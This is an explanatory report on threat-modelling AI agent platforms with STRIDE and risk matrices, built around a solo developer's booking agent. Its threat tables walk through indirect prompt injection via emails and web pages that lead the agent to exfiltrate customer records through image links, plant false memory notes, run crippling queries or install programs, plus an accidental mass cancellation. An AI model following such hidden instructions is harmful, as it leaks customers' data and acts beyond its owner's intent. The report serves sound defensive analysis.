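# Threat-modelling AI agent platforms with STRIDE and risk matrices: how threats are scored and what the scores can show

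## Agent platforms, threat models and risk matrices

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by running a command or sending an email. An agent platform is the system that runs agents: the model, its tools and memory, its message channels, its permissions and any add-ons. Agents often read text from strangers while they have access to private data and accounts, so people who build or deploy a platform need to work out what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what to do about it.

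Two common threat-modelling tools, STRIDE and the risk matrix, are older than AI agents. STRIDE, first written down at Microsoft in 1999, is a set of six threat classes that teams use as a prompt when they list threats. A risk matrix, which comes from military safety standards, is a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood and impact categories. A team typically lists threats with STRIDE, rates each one in a matrix, adds protective measures and then states how much risk remains.

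### How an agent platform handles a request

*Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, divides a single-agent system into four parts: an application that contains the agent's code, one or more language models, the tools and outside services the agent can call, and stores for long-term memory and reference documents.

In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) apply their own threat-modelling method to a small business with all of these parts. A solo developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The developer gives it instructions over the messaging app Telegram, and an email plug-in lets it read and answer customer support mail. It can run shell commands, browse the web, edit files, send messages and search its long-term memory. It can also query the live database of customers, bookings and invoices through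 the shell. Sandboxing is off by default, so its commands do not run in an isolated environment that would limit what they can reach.

Suppose a customer emails to say that a booking has disappeared. The platform fetches the email and adds its text to the model's input, alongside the developer's standing instructions, the recent conversation and perhaps some notes from memory. The model produces text that includes a tool call, in this case a shell command to look up the customer's bookings. Ordinary program code runs the command and adds the result to the input. The model then produces two more calls, first one to reply to the customer and then one to save a note about the case. Weeks later, the platform may load that note into the model's input for a different task.

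In the deployment that Van hamme and colleagues describe, no human approves any of these steps. The database command runs with the developer's access rights, regardless of who wrote the text that led to it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker sends the text to the model. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a person who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1. In indirect injection, the agent encounters the text inside other content it reads, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction to approve the application in a CV that a screening system will read.

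The booking agent is vulnerable to the same trick. In the attack that Van hamme and colleagues analyse, a malicious customer sends a support email with an attachment. The attachment contains instructions, hidden in HTML comments or invisible characters, to look up other customers' records and send them out. The agent could email the records or put them in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply to the developer. In the second case, the Telegram app would send the data to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image. The whole sequence fits within a single agent turn.

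SQL injection is a related weakness in older software, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Schneier on Security treats SQL injection, prompt injection and several other attacks as cases of one problem, the mixing of data with commands. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the resemblance but considers the comparison dangerous, because SQL injection has a reliable fix. Programmers can use parameterised queries, which pass user input to the database separately from the command, so the database engine never interprets that input as a command.

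A language model has no such slot. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers can train a model to give priority to certain instructions, label outside content as data, or run a detector over incoming text. These measures make attacks harder, but they are attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, which is why David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

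An older security term for a program in this position is "confused deputy", which means a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should assume some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can do when one does. The post quotes a rule of thumb that, while an agent processes someone's text, its privileges should be reduced to those of the person who wrote it. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the customer database.

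### The four questions of threat modelling

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by a working group of fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. It organises the work around four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates their wording to trial and revision between 2006 and 2014. The table lists the tools that help answer each question, with the booking agent as the example.

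| Question | Tools | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are we working on? | Data flow diagram | Customer email reaches an agent that can query the live database |
| What can go wrong? | STRIDE, attack trees | A customer hides instructions in an email and obtains other customers' records |
| What are we going to do about it? | Likelihood and impact ratings, risk matrix, choice of controls | The risk is very high, so restrict whom the agent may email and clean the links in its replies |
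| Did we do a good enough job? | Tests of the controls, rating of the remaining risk, review | The remaining risk is moderate, provided that both controls work |

A data flow diagram shows a system's processes and data stores, the outside parties that interact with it, and the data that moves between them. An attack tree breaks a harmful outcome into the steps and alternative routes that lead to it.

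STRIDE helps a team find threats but offers no scale for rating their size. The matrix provides that scale, but it covers only the threats the team has already listed. If nobody listed the email attack, nobody will rate it, and the finished matrix will look just as complete without it.

Rating is also only part of the third question. Shostack lists four responses to a risk: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. The risk level alone does not determine which one is right. The developer could eliminate the email threat by removing the email plug-in, but would then have to answer support mail by hand.

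The fourth question has two versions. Shostack's original asks whether the team did "a good job", and the Manifesto changed this to "a good enough job" with beginners in mind. Shostack sees merit in the change but says that "good enough" is hard to assess. *Threat Modeling*, an earlier article that Shostack wrote with Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, acknowledged in 2006 that the field had no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

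### STRIDE and the security properties behind it

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE in *The threats to our products*, published in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999. They recommended that every product team use it during design, and described identifying threats as the first step of a longer process, followed by looking for vulnerabilities in the finished code and closing them. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* credits the paper with being the first to give structure to the search for threats, where earlier work had mostly presented experts' conclusions. The paper itself stayed inside Microsoft for more than a decade, although Hernan and colleagues described the method in the company's public developer magazine in 2006.

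Their article pairs each class with the security property it violates. The examples below come from the 1999 paper, with some of the wording updated.

| Class | Property it violates | Meaning of the property | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | The system establishes who its users are | Forged email |
| Tampering | Integrity | Only the right people change data, and only in proper ways | Altering data as it crosses a network |
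| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Users cannot act and later deny it | Deleting a file where no log records the deletion |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Only the intended people can see data | Reading a file without permission |
| Denial of service | Availability | The system is ready when people need it | One process taking up all the processor time |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The system explicitly allows or refuses access to resources | An ordinary user gaining administrator rights |

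Because each class of threat is paired with one of these six properties, a team can look for threats by going through its design and asking how each property might fail. One incident can involve several classes. For example, someone who impersonates an administrator (spoofing) can then shut the system down (denial of service).

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE to novices, who might otherwise overlook whole categories of threat, but warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. STRIDE's categories also predate language models and fit agents imperfectly.

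### Threats, controls and risk

A threat is a specific way harm could occur, whether through an attacker or by accident. Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition included any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. They distinguished a threat from a *vulnerability*, a weakness that makes a threat possible, and from an *attack*, an action an intruder takes to exploit that weakness.

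Accidental threats become important with agents. In another scenario from Van hamme and colleagues, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the payment condition, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. Customers receive false cancellation notices and the payment system starts to issue refunds. A team that considered only attackers would miss this threat.

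Risk combines impact, which is how bad the consequences are if a harmful event happens, and likelihood, which is how probable the event is over a given period and amount of use. A likelihood figure means little unless that period and amount of use are stated. If each malicious email had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a theft, independent of the others, ten such emails in a year would give about a 1% chance of at least one theft, and a thousand would give about 63%.

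A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a threat. Inherent risk is the risk without controls, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines inherent risk as the risk to an entity if management takes no direct action to alter its severity.

NIST's glossary gives more than one definition of *residual risk*. Two of them refer to the portion of risk left after security measures "have been applied", and a third requires that the organisation has both documented and performed its responses. Under any of these definitions, a control that is only planned does not count. NIST's older guidance allowed assessors to take planned controls into account when they rated likelihood, so a reader who sees a low residual rating should check whether the controls behind it are running yet.

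### The risk matrix

The risk matrix grew out of American weapons programmes. The US Department of Defense issued its first system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969. It defined levels of hazard severity but contained no matrix. According to a history from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, the revision of June 1977 required programmes to consider how probable a hazard was, and added frequency categories to the existing severity categories. The third version, from 1984, combined the two scales in qualitative matrices in an appendix, according to McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*. These had five rows, from "frequent" to "improbable", and four columns, from "catastrophic" to "negligible".

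Later versions assigned probabilities to the rows. "Frequent" meant a probability above one in ten, and "improbable" meant less than one in a million. McAllister, of the US Air Force, and Turner, of the defence company Raytheon, write that a committee chose these numbers. The scale jumps from one in a thousand to one in a million because the committee had too few levels to change by a factor of ten at each step, and people in the munitions field had picked one in a million because it seemed unapproachable. The 1993 version did not specify whether the probabilities applied to a single item or to a whole fleet.

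The risk matrix spread to many industries and to computer security. In July 2002 NIST published a guide to risk in information technology systems with a matrix of three likelihood levels by three impact levels, and tied each result to an action. A high risk required a corrective plan as soon as possible, while the official in charge could accept a low one. NIST acknowledged in the guide that the ratings might be subjective. The guide's successor, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), cautions that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement. Critics go further and dispute whether matrices rank risks correctly.

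Van hamme and colleagues base their method on the 2012 guide and also use a three-by-three matrix. The theft of customer records by email appears twice in the matrix here, once under the agent's default settings and once with two controls added.

| | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Moderate (3) | High (6) | **Very High (9): data theft, default settings** |
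| **Moderate likelihood** | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| **Low likelihood** | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | **Moderate (3): data theft, two controls added** |

The impact is high because a leak of personal data has regulatory consequences. The likelihood is high under the default settings because any customer can write to the support address, the attack takes little technical skill and nothing stops the agent from sending data out. Van hamme and colleagues first tried a sandbox that blocked network access for the agent's shell commands. The rating stayed at 9 because the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and could still send the data out.

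Van hamme and colleagues then considered adding a list of approved email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites suspicious links in the agent's replies. With both controls, they lowered the likelihood to low, and the rating fell from 9 to 3. Neither control stops the injection, and they left its likelihood at high because the agent's job is to read customer email. They assigned the likelihoods by expert judgement, so the lower rating is not a measured fall in successful attacks. They name test results and operational logs as ways to calibrate the likelihoods better.

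## Drawing the platform and listing threats with STRIDE

In a STRIDE analysis, the team draws the system, works out which of the six classes apply to each part, looks for concrete threats in those classes and writes them down. The booking platform is small enough to take through all four steps. Van hamme and colleagues describe its configuration and assets, but instead of using STRIDE they start from business impacts and trace each one back through an attack tree. The flow and threat tables below are this report's own application of STRIDE to their deployment, although several of the threats come from their scenarios.

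### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

OpenClaw runs on the developer's workstation. Its central program, the gateway, receives Telegram messages and email, assembles the model's input and sends it to the model provider, Anthropic. When the model's output contains a tool call, the gateway passes shell and file commands to a separate tool engine. The web browser and the tool that sends messages run on the gateway's side. The agent shares the production database with the booking website, a program that processes payments and a reporting dashboard.

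Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets: the API credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the conversation history and long-term memory, the agent application itself, the production database and the platform's end users. The workspace is sensitive because, besides source code, it holds a file with the database password and keys to outside services. End users are included because an attacker who controls the agent can deceive them by writing to them in the developer's name.

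The table lists the data flows except customers' ordinary use of the website. It groups the website, payment program and dashboard into one process, "booking software".

| Data flow | What moves | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Developer – gateway | Telegram instructions and replies | Public messaging service to workstation |
| Customers – gateway | Support email, attachments, replies | Anyone who knows the address to workstation |
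| Internet sites – gateway | Web pages the agent browses | Anyone who can publish a page to workstation |
| Model provider – gateway | Assembled input; output with tool calls | Workstation to outside company |
| Gateway – tool engine | Shell and file commands | Model output to running command |
| Gateway – memory and history | Notes and past conversations | Earlier task to current task |
| Gateway – credentials and settings | API key, configuration | None |
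| Tool engine – credentials and settings | Any file the developer can open | None while sandboxing is off |
| Tool engine – workspace | Code, scripts, passwords | None while sandboxing is off |
| Tool engine – database | Queries and customer records | Workstation to production system |
| Tool engine – internet sites | Downloads and uploads by shell command | Workstation to anyone |
| Booking software – database | Bookings, payments, reports | None |

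A diagram copied from a network plan would miss some of these lines. A note that the agent saved while reading a stranger's email can return weeks later as if the developer had written it, even though no network connection lies between the earlier task and the current one. Nobody designed the flow from the tool engine to the credentials either, which exists because sandboxing is off.

### Two ways through the diagram

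In STRIDE-per-element, the analyst visits each element of the diagram in turn and considers only the classes that apply to its type. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, give this mapping:

| Element | Classes to consider | Example on the booking platform |
|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | A customer |
| Process | All six | The gateway |
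| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | The production database |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Support email |

The booking platform has 4 outside parties, 3 processes, 4 stores and 12 flows, which make (4 × 2) + (3 × 6) + (4 × 3) + (12 × 3) = 74 combinations of element and threat class. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a larger system, which a small company uses to read customers' emails and write market reports for them. It has 2 outside parties, 10 processes, 7 stores and 27 flows, which make 166 combinations. They kept the work manageable by analysing only the processes that language models support and the flows into and out of those processes.

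Each combination can contain several threats. Scandariato and colleagues observed student teams working with a catalogue of 12 threat trees. The teams' diagrams averaged only about 14 elements, but an exhaustive analysis would have produced 214 threats per diagram. Microsoft's documentation therefore allows "reduction", in which the analyst treats similar elements as one. On an agent platform this needs care. Support email and the developer's Telegram messages are both incoming text, but merging them would hide whether the text came from a stranger or the owner.

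The shape chosen for an element also affects which threats the team considers. The table of flows treats the model provider as an outside party, for which the mapping lists only spoofing and repudiation. If the team drew the model as a process, it would consider all six STRIDE classes.

STRIDE-per-interaction examines connected pairs of elements. *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2021) gives the example of a sensor that sends data to a home gateway. When an outside party passes input to a process, the analyst considers spoofing and repudiation. Here, someone might impersonate the sensor, or the gateway might later deny receiving the data. On the booking platform, "customer sends email to gateway" is the same kind of interaction. The reference table for this variant is much larger, and Shostack calls the variant "too complex to use without a reference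 chart handy".

Neither variant covers an attack from start to finish. The theft of customer records passes from the customer through the gateway, the model, the tool engine and the database, then back to the gateway and out to the attacker, and a single element or pair contains only part of that path. Tuma reports that practitioners in the car industry wanted a way to analyse such end-to-end scenarios. A team using either variant can get some of the benefit by tracing each outside input through the diagram until it reaches an asset.

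### A worked table of threats

Each entry below lists where the threat enters, which component it affects, what happens and who is harmed. "Hidden text" means instructions that the agent reads but a person would probably not notice.

| Class | Entry point | Component | Threat and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Web page | Message tool in the gateway | Hidden text makes the agent email customers a link to a false login page in the developer's name, and they give away their passwords |
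| Tampering | Support email | Long-term memory | Hidden text makes the agent save a note that the sender always pays in advance, and the agent later marks the sender's unpaid bookings as paid |
| Tampering, by accident | Developer's Telegram request | Tool engine and database | The agent omits the payment condition from a command and cancels paid bookings, which leads to false notices and refunds |
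| Repudiation | Support email | Tool engine and database | Hidden text makes the agent mark the sender's invoice as paid; the database log names only the developer's login, so the sender can deny any part in it and the developer cannot recover the money |
| Information disclosure | Attachment to a support email | Database and message tool | Hidden text makes the agent send other customers' records to an outside address, and their personal data leaks |
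| Denial of service | Web page | Tool engine and database | Hidden text makes the agent run a query that pairs every booking with every other, and bookings and payments stop for all customers |
| Elevation of privilege | Web page | Tool engine | Hidden text makes the agent download and run a program, which gives a stranger the developer's rights on the workstation |

The denial-of-service attack needs only one short database command, which would produce 10 billion pairs from 100,000 bookings. Van hamme and colleagues name a competitor as the attacker. The competitor could put the command on a page that the developer asks the agent to research.

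Some entries depend on assumptions, which the team should write beside them. The repudiation threat, for example, is listed on the assumption that no log connects a database command with the email that led to it. If the developer later adds such a log, the written assumption lets readers see why the entry no longer holds as written.

Several threats also fit more than one class. The theft of the records is information disclosure, but it works because the agent uses the developer's database rights to follow instructions in a stranger's text, which is elevation of privilege. The team should record such a threat once, with both classes, so that nobody later scores it as two risks. Long arguments about the right class are rarely worth the time, because the classes are meant to help the team find threats.

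### From a label to a threat that can be scored

The label "prompt injection" fits six of the seven rows, so it is too broad to be an entry by itself. It could mean a leak of every customer's personal data or a single unpaid invoice, which need different ratings and controls.

A team might list the threat "a customer email makes the agent send other customers' records to an outside address". To rate its likelihood, the team can ask who can write to the support address and whether anything checks the recipients of outgoing mail. To rate its impact, it can ask how many records the agent can reach and what a leak would cost. The team can also use this description to find places for a control, such as the database login or the list of permitted recipients.

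Professionals write vague entries too. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed two teams of industrial experts analysing a phone app that updates the software in vehicles. The team that used STRIDE-per-element recorded 27 threats. The researchers judged 12 correct and none wrong. The other 15 gave neither a realistic attack nor a weakness and were too vague to assess. One read: "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." In the recordings, the team agreed that the phone could be hacked and moved on without discussing how.

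The other team had discussed eight of the threats in those 15 vague entries, found a possible attack for each and decided that it was not feasible. It had also properly described another of the 15, which turned out to be a high-priority threat. A vague entry can therefore lead people to waste effort on an infeasible attack or overlook a serious threat. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early, so lack of time does not explain the vagueness.

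### How many threats people find

Researchers measure a threat list by its *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that the team found. If TP is the number of correct threats, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number the team missed, then precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system that had no security controls yet. Most of the threats they reported were correct, but they missed almost two-thirds of the threats on the researchers' list. One team found 53 threats and missed 2 (a recall of 0.96), while another found 8 and missed 52 (a recall of 0.13). Teams that spent more time did not find more threats.

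Two controlled experiments later compared the variants on a home monitoring system. Tuma reports the first, with 110 students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) reports the second, a replication with 45 students.

| Study and variant | Teams | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, per-element, first two years | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
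| Same study, third year, system with login and access controls | 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Tuma, per-element | 14 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| Tuma, per-interaction | 13 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.27 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per-element | 12 | 0.40 | Not measured | 2.5 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per-interaction | 10 | 0.43 | Not measured | 3.57 |

The only statistically significant difference between the variants in these figures is per-element's higher recall in the first experiment. The replication did not measure recall, so it could not test that result. The variant that was faster in one experiment was slower in the other, and neither difference was significant. These results give little reason to choose one variant over the other.

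Not all the hourly rates in the table are comparable, because the studies measured time and judged correctness differently. Scandariato and colleagues added up the hours of every team member, while the two experiments timed each team as a whole. Scandariato and colleagues' figure of 1.8 also leaves out the time spent writing the threats down, and falls to 0.9 when that time is included. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the students put it in the wrong STRIDE class or gave no description, and one team that listed dozens of categories without descriptions had 7 correct entries and 63 wrong ones.

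Another weakness of recall is that somebody has to decide which threats exist. Scandariato and colleagues used the applicable entries in a published catalogue, so a threat outside the catalogue could not count as missed. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, avoided part of this problem by using two applications whose makers had deliberately included 70 known flaws. They gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications to Microsoft's STRIDE-based Threat Modeling Tool, then had an expert check how many of the flaws were covered by the threats it listed.

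The tool covered 39 of the 70 flaws. It missed all 10 flaws in the AI assistant that one of the applications, a mock bank, used for customer support. Outside the assistant it covered 39 of 60, or 65%. This was one automated tool with a fixed library of threats, and a person who knows about prompt injection might well have done better. Still, the result shows that a STRIDE tool can produce a respectable list of threats for the conventional parts of a system while producing nothing useful for the AI part.

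Adamov and colleagues also tested their own tool, which uses a language model with STRIDE and several catalogues of AI threats. Its best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws, including all 10 in the assistant. The best result for the bank combined two runs in which the tool had extra documentation. With only the diagram, it covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, while Microsoft's tool covered 35. The measure ignores irrelevant threats, so a team can't use it to estimate how much sorting the list would need.

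There is little evidence about professionals. In the vehicle study, the other team of experts used a variant that starts with the valuable assets and follows them through the diagram. That team found 8 high-priority threats, including all 4 that the STRIDE team found. A journal article by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, also titled *Finding security threats that matter*, adds a second company. It reports that the approaches yielded equal numbers of threats in a given time, but that the asset-first teams again found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on quality. The vehicle study had seven participants, and its authors suspected that team dynamics explained some of the differences in how the teams worked.

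STRIDE can improve a design even when the list of threats is incomplete. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues compared the security requirements that four teams wrote before and after the analysis. Beforehand, every team had assumed that some form of login existed. Afterwards, the teams asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted transmission of credentials, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come because the teams had spent more time on the system.

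### What Microsoft changes for AI systems

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* keeps the basic procedure but widens its scope and starts with what the team wants to protect. These assets include users' safety, their trust in the system and the integrity of the agent's actions, as well as data and credentials. The team also decides early what the system must never do. A rule for the booking agent might be that it never sends a customer's data to anyone else. The team can then search the diagram for every way the agent could break that rule.

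The diagram must show the system as it runs, which may differ from the design documents. Microsoft wants teams to map how the platform assembles the model's input, which outside sources feed into it, which tools the agent can call and how the platform enforces human approval. Microsoft treats the assembly of the input as a separate security boundary. In the booking platform, that boundary lies inside the gateway, where a customer's email joins the developer's instructions. An ordinary diagram would hide this boundary because it shows the gateway as a single process.

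Microsoft also asks teams to model accidents, such as people trusting a wrong answer or using the system for something its designers did not intend. If the agent wrongly tells the developer that an invoice is unpaid, and the developer cancels the booking, the harm occurs without an attacker or a faulty tool call.

Microsoft's largest departure is in how it prioritises threats. It says that multiplying impact by likelihood does not work for very large systems, because behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may still occur thousands of times a day. It recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood to inform the response. For example, rare but severe failures might go to a person for review, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

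At a failure rate of one in a million, a thousand such failures a day would require a billion interactions a day. An agent that handled 100 messages a day would meet one about every 27 years. For a solo developer, the argument is therefore much weaker for accidents. It is stronger for attacks, because an attacker can choose the wording and try again, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use may be far too low.

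Microsoft reports no test of whether teams that follow this advice find more threats. The vehicle studies give some support for starting with assets, but they had few participants and looked at conventional software.

### Signs of an incomplete list

A reader can check a threat list against the diagram without redoing the analysis. Every flow that crosses a trust boundary should have at least one listed threat or a stated reason for having none. The seven-row table above fails this check because it lists no threats for the flow to the model provider. Customer records leave the workstation through that flow whenever the agent reads them, and an outage at the provider would stop the agent from answering support mail. The table also omits the threat that someone takes over the developer's Telegram account and gives the agent orders. Using the per-element mapping would have caught this threat,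 since the mapping assigns spoofing to every outside party.

The diagram may be incomplete. Each tool switched on in the platform's configuration should appear in the diagram where it runs. In the booking deployment, a single box marked "tools" would hide that the message tool runs outside the sandbox. A diagram that ends at the gateway would also omit flows that do not pass through the platform, such as the Telegram app's request for an image on the attacker's server.

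Threat lists also often miss third-party code. The booking agent's email plug-in comes from the OpenClaw community, and a malicious update could copy all the support mail, but the worked table doesn't include this threat. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI systems to their case and found limited support for software supply chain threats, so a team can't rely on a newer method to identify them.

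A STRIDE class with few or no threats is also worth rechecking, because the team may have overlooked some. Student teams in both controlled experiments reported the fewest threats for repudiation and elevation of privilege, while in the study by Scandariato and colleagues they overlooked denial of service most often. A written decision to dismiss a class is useful only if it gives a good reason. In the vehicle study, the STRIDE team overlooked five threats that the other team found, four of them high-priority. Its notes on the places where it missed threats included the statement "Repudiation is not a problem," with no reason given.

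A list can pass all these checks and still miss many threats, so it is useful to compare it with one that a second team made independently. The two vehicle teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, but only 6 appeared on both lists. Together they found 19, and each team missed at least 6 of them.

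## Adapting STRIDE where an agent does not fit it

STRIDE, as usually applied, assumes that each part of a diagram has one role and that trust boundaries stay where the team drew them. It also tends to focus attention on attackers. This approach fits agents badly, and several authors have responded by adding new classes, layers or catalogues of attacks. There is little evidence so far on whether these additions help find more threats.

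### One agent, several kinds of element

STRIDE-per-element assigns threat classes by element type, so the team has to decide what type an agent is. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a post by a security testing company, points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The booking agent, for example, runs commands, keeps notes, carries customer records from the database to Telegram and writes to customers in the developer's name.

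When the team draws the agent as a process, all six STRIDE classes apply to it, but the team can still miss some classes for parts of the agent it draws separately. The booking diagram shows memory as a data store, and the mapping does not list elevation of privilege for data stores. An analyst who followed the mapping strictly would not look for that threat at the memory store, even though a note planted there through a customer's email could lead the agent to run a command with the developer's rights weeks later.

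An agent's role also differs from one part of the system to another. To the production database, the booking agent is a trusted user with a valid login, but once a stranger's email steers the agent, an attacker can act through that login. Bishop Fox says that some organisations therefore begin by treating their own agents as insider threats. The booking platform's developer would ask what each tool would permit if the agent's requests were hostile.

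Simple agents may not raise this problem. Bishop Fox describes a corporate travel assistant that only retrieves approved vendors and employee profiles from an internal database. Replacing it with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats, so STRIDE works well. STRIDE becomes harder to apply when the assistant can also buy flights from outside vendors and write to the travel approvals database.

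### Boundaries that depend on what the agent reads

In conventional software, programmers decide in advance which inputs can lead to which actions. An agent might respond to one message by reading a file, running a command, querying a database and sending the result to an outside address. Each action crosses a different trust boundary, and the message can influence which boundaries the agent crosses. Leath and Huang (2026) conclude in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that an agent's trust boundaries are dynamic.

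The connection between inputs and actions changes from task to task, although the lines on the diagram stay the same. On the booking platform, text reaches the model from Telegram, email, web pages and memory. The agent can act on the database, the workspace, the credentials, outside websites and customers' inboxes. Any of the four sources could drive an action on any of the five targets, which makes 20 routes. Analysing one element at a time leaves out which source is behind an action.

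A team can show this in an ordinary diagram by drawing a boundary wherever the model's output becomes a tool call. It should then trust that output no more than the least trusted text in the model's input. The booking diagram already has such a boundary between the gateway and the tool engine. But the message tool runs inside the gateway, so the team would need to draw that tool as a separate process to show a boundary there.

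### Harm without an attacker

The booking agent mistakenly cancelled paid bookings after a routine request from the developer, with no attacker involved. This still fits STRIDE as accidental tampering, but other mistakes are harder to classify. Bishop Fox's travel assistant might buy a flight for the wrong employee, choose the wrong San Jose or book a later year because the fare is lower. In each case, the login is genuine, the assistant has permission to buy and the vendor's records are accurate. An analyst could call the result an integrity failure, since the employee asked for something else, but the usual defences against tampering would not catch it. Bishop Fox suggests asking for an employee number and a year when a request is ambiguous, and setting firm limits on spending.

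The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes STRIDE+LM, an extension that adds two classes, "Lack of Accountability" and "Misunderstanding". "Misunderstanding" covers bad assessments that a model makes because it lacks context, so the mistaken cancellation would fit there. It also covers assessments that an attacker has distorted, so it overlaps with the existing classes.

### Where prompt injection belongs

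Published frameworks classify prompt injection differently. OSSASAI, a draft open standard for agent security from January 2026, places both direct and indirect injection under tampering. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) redefines elevation of privilege as "alignment bypass", or getting past a model's safeguards, and treats indirect injection as a way to do this. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh class for attacks specific to AI agents. A table in Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, allows a threat to belong to several classes.

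Different STRIDE classes fit different stages of the same attack. The theft of customer records involves information disclosure and elevation of privilege. It also involves tampering, because hidden text alters the agent's input, and spoofing, because that text is presented as the developer's instructions.

OSSASAI's own example has this difficulty. A web page tells an agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send them to the attacker. OSSASAI classifies this as injection followed by tool abuse, which puts the attack under tampering and then elevation of privilege. The classification omits information disclosure, although OSSASAI's list of threats places credential exposure there. OSSASAI also gives the example the code for direct injection, but the attack is indirect.

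The choice of STRIDE class matters mainly because it suggests which controls to use. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) recommends access control or encryption for information disclosure threats. Encrypting the booking database would not stop the theft, because the agent's login lets it read the records. Elevation of privilege suggests narrowing the agent's database rights, which would limit what an attacker could obtain. Tampering suggests checking incoming text, but a team that considered only tampering might add an imperfect filter and no other control.

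The choice also changes the number of threats in each class. Six of the seven threats in the previous section's worked table use hidden text, and the seventh is the accidental cancellation. The table below shows how many of the seven fall in each class under four filing rules.

| Filing rule | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege | Agent-specific |
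|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By resulting harm, as in the worked table | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No such class |
| All injection as tampering | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No such class |
| All injection as elevation of privilege | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | No such class |
| All injection as agent-specific | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The number of threats in each STRIDE class is weak evidence of where a platform is most exposed. *AegisShield* (2025) describes a tool that generates three threats for every class, so the tool's counts are equal by design. The paper also compares the tool's output with 243 threats from case studies, in which repudiation is the rarest class, and interprets the imbalance as a sign of how threats occur in the real world. The imbalance could just as well reflect which threats the case-study writers looked for and how they classified them.

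The STRIDE class a team assigns to a threat does not change the size of the risk. The same customers can send the same email, and the agent can reach the same records, whatever the team calls the attack. If a threat's rating changes when someone moves it to another class, at least one of the ratings is wrong.

### A seventh class and a revised six

ASTRIDE adds a class, "A", to STRIDE for prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and attacks on the model's reasoning. This reminds the team to look for these attacks, but the class is defined by the kind of system attacked, whereas each original class corresponds to a security property that fails. The label "A" is therefore less help in choosing a control than the original labels are.

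ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several models that can process images each examine an architecture diagram and list threats to its components. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, then combines the lists into one threat model. The software can analyse only what the diagram shows, so it would not notice if the diagram omitted the path from the tool engine to the credentials.

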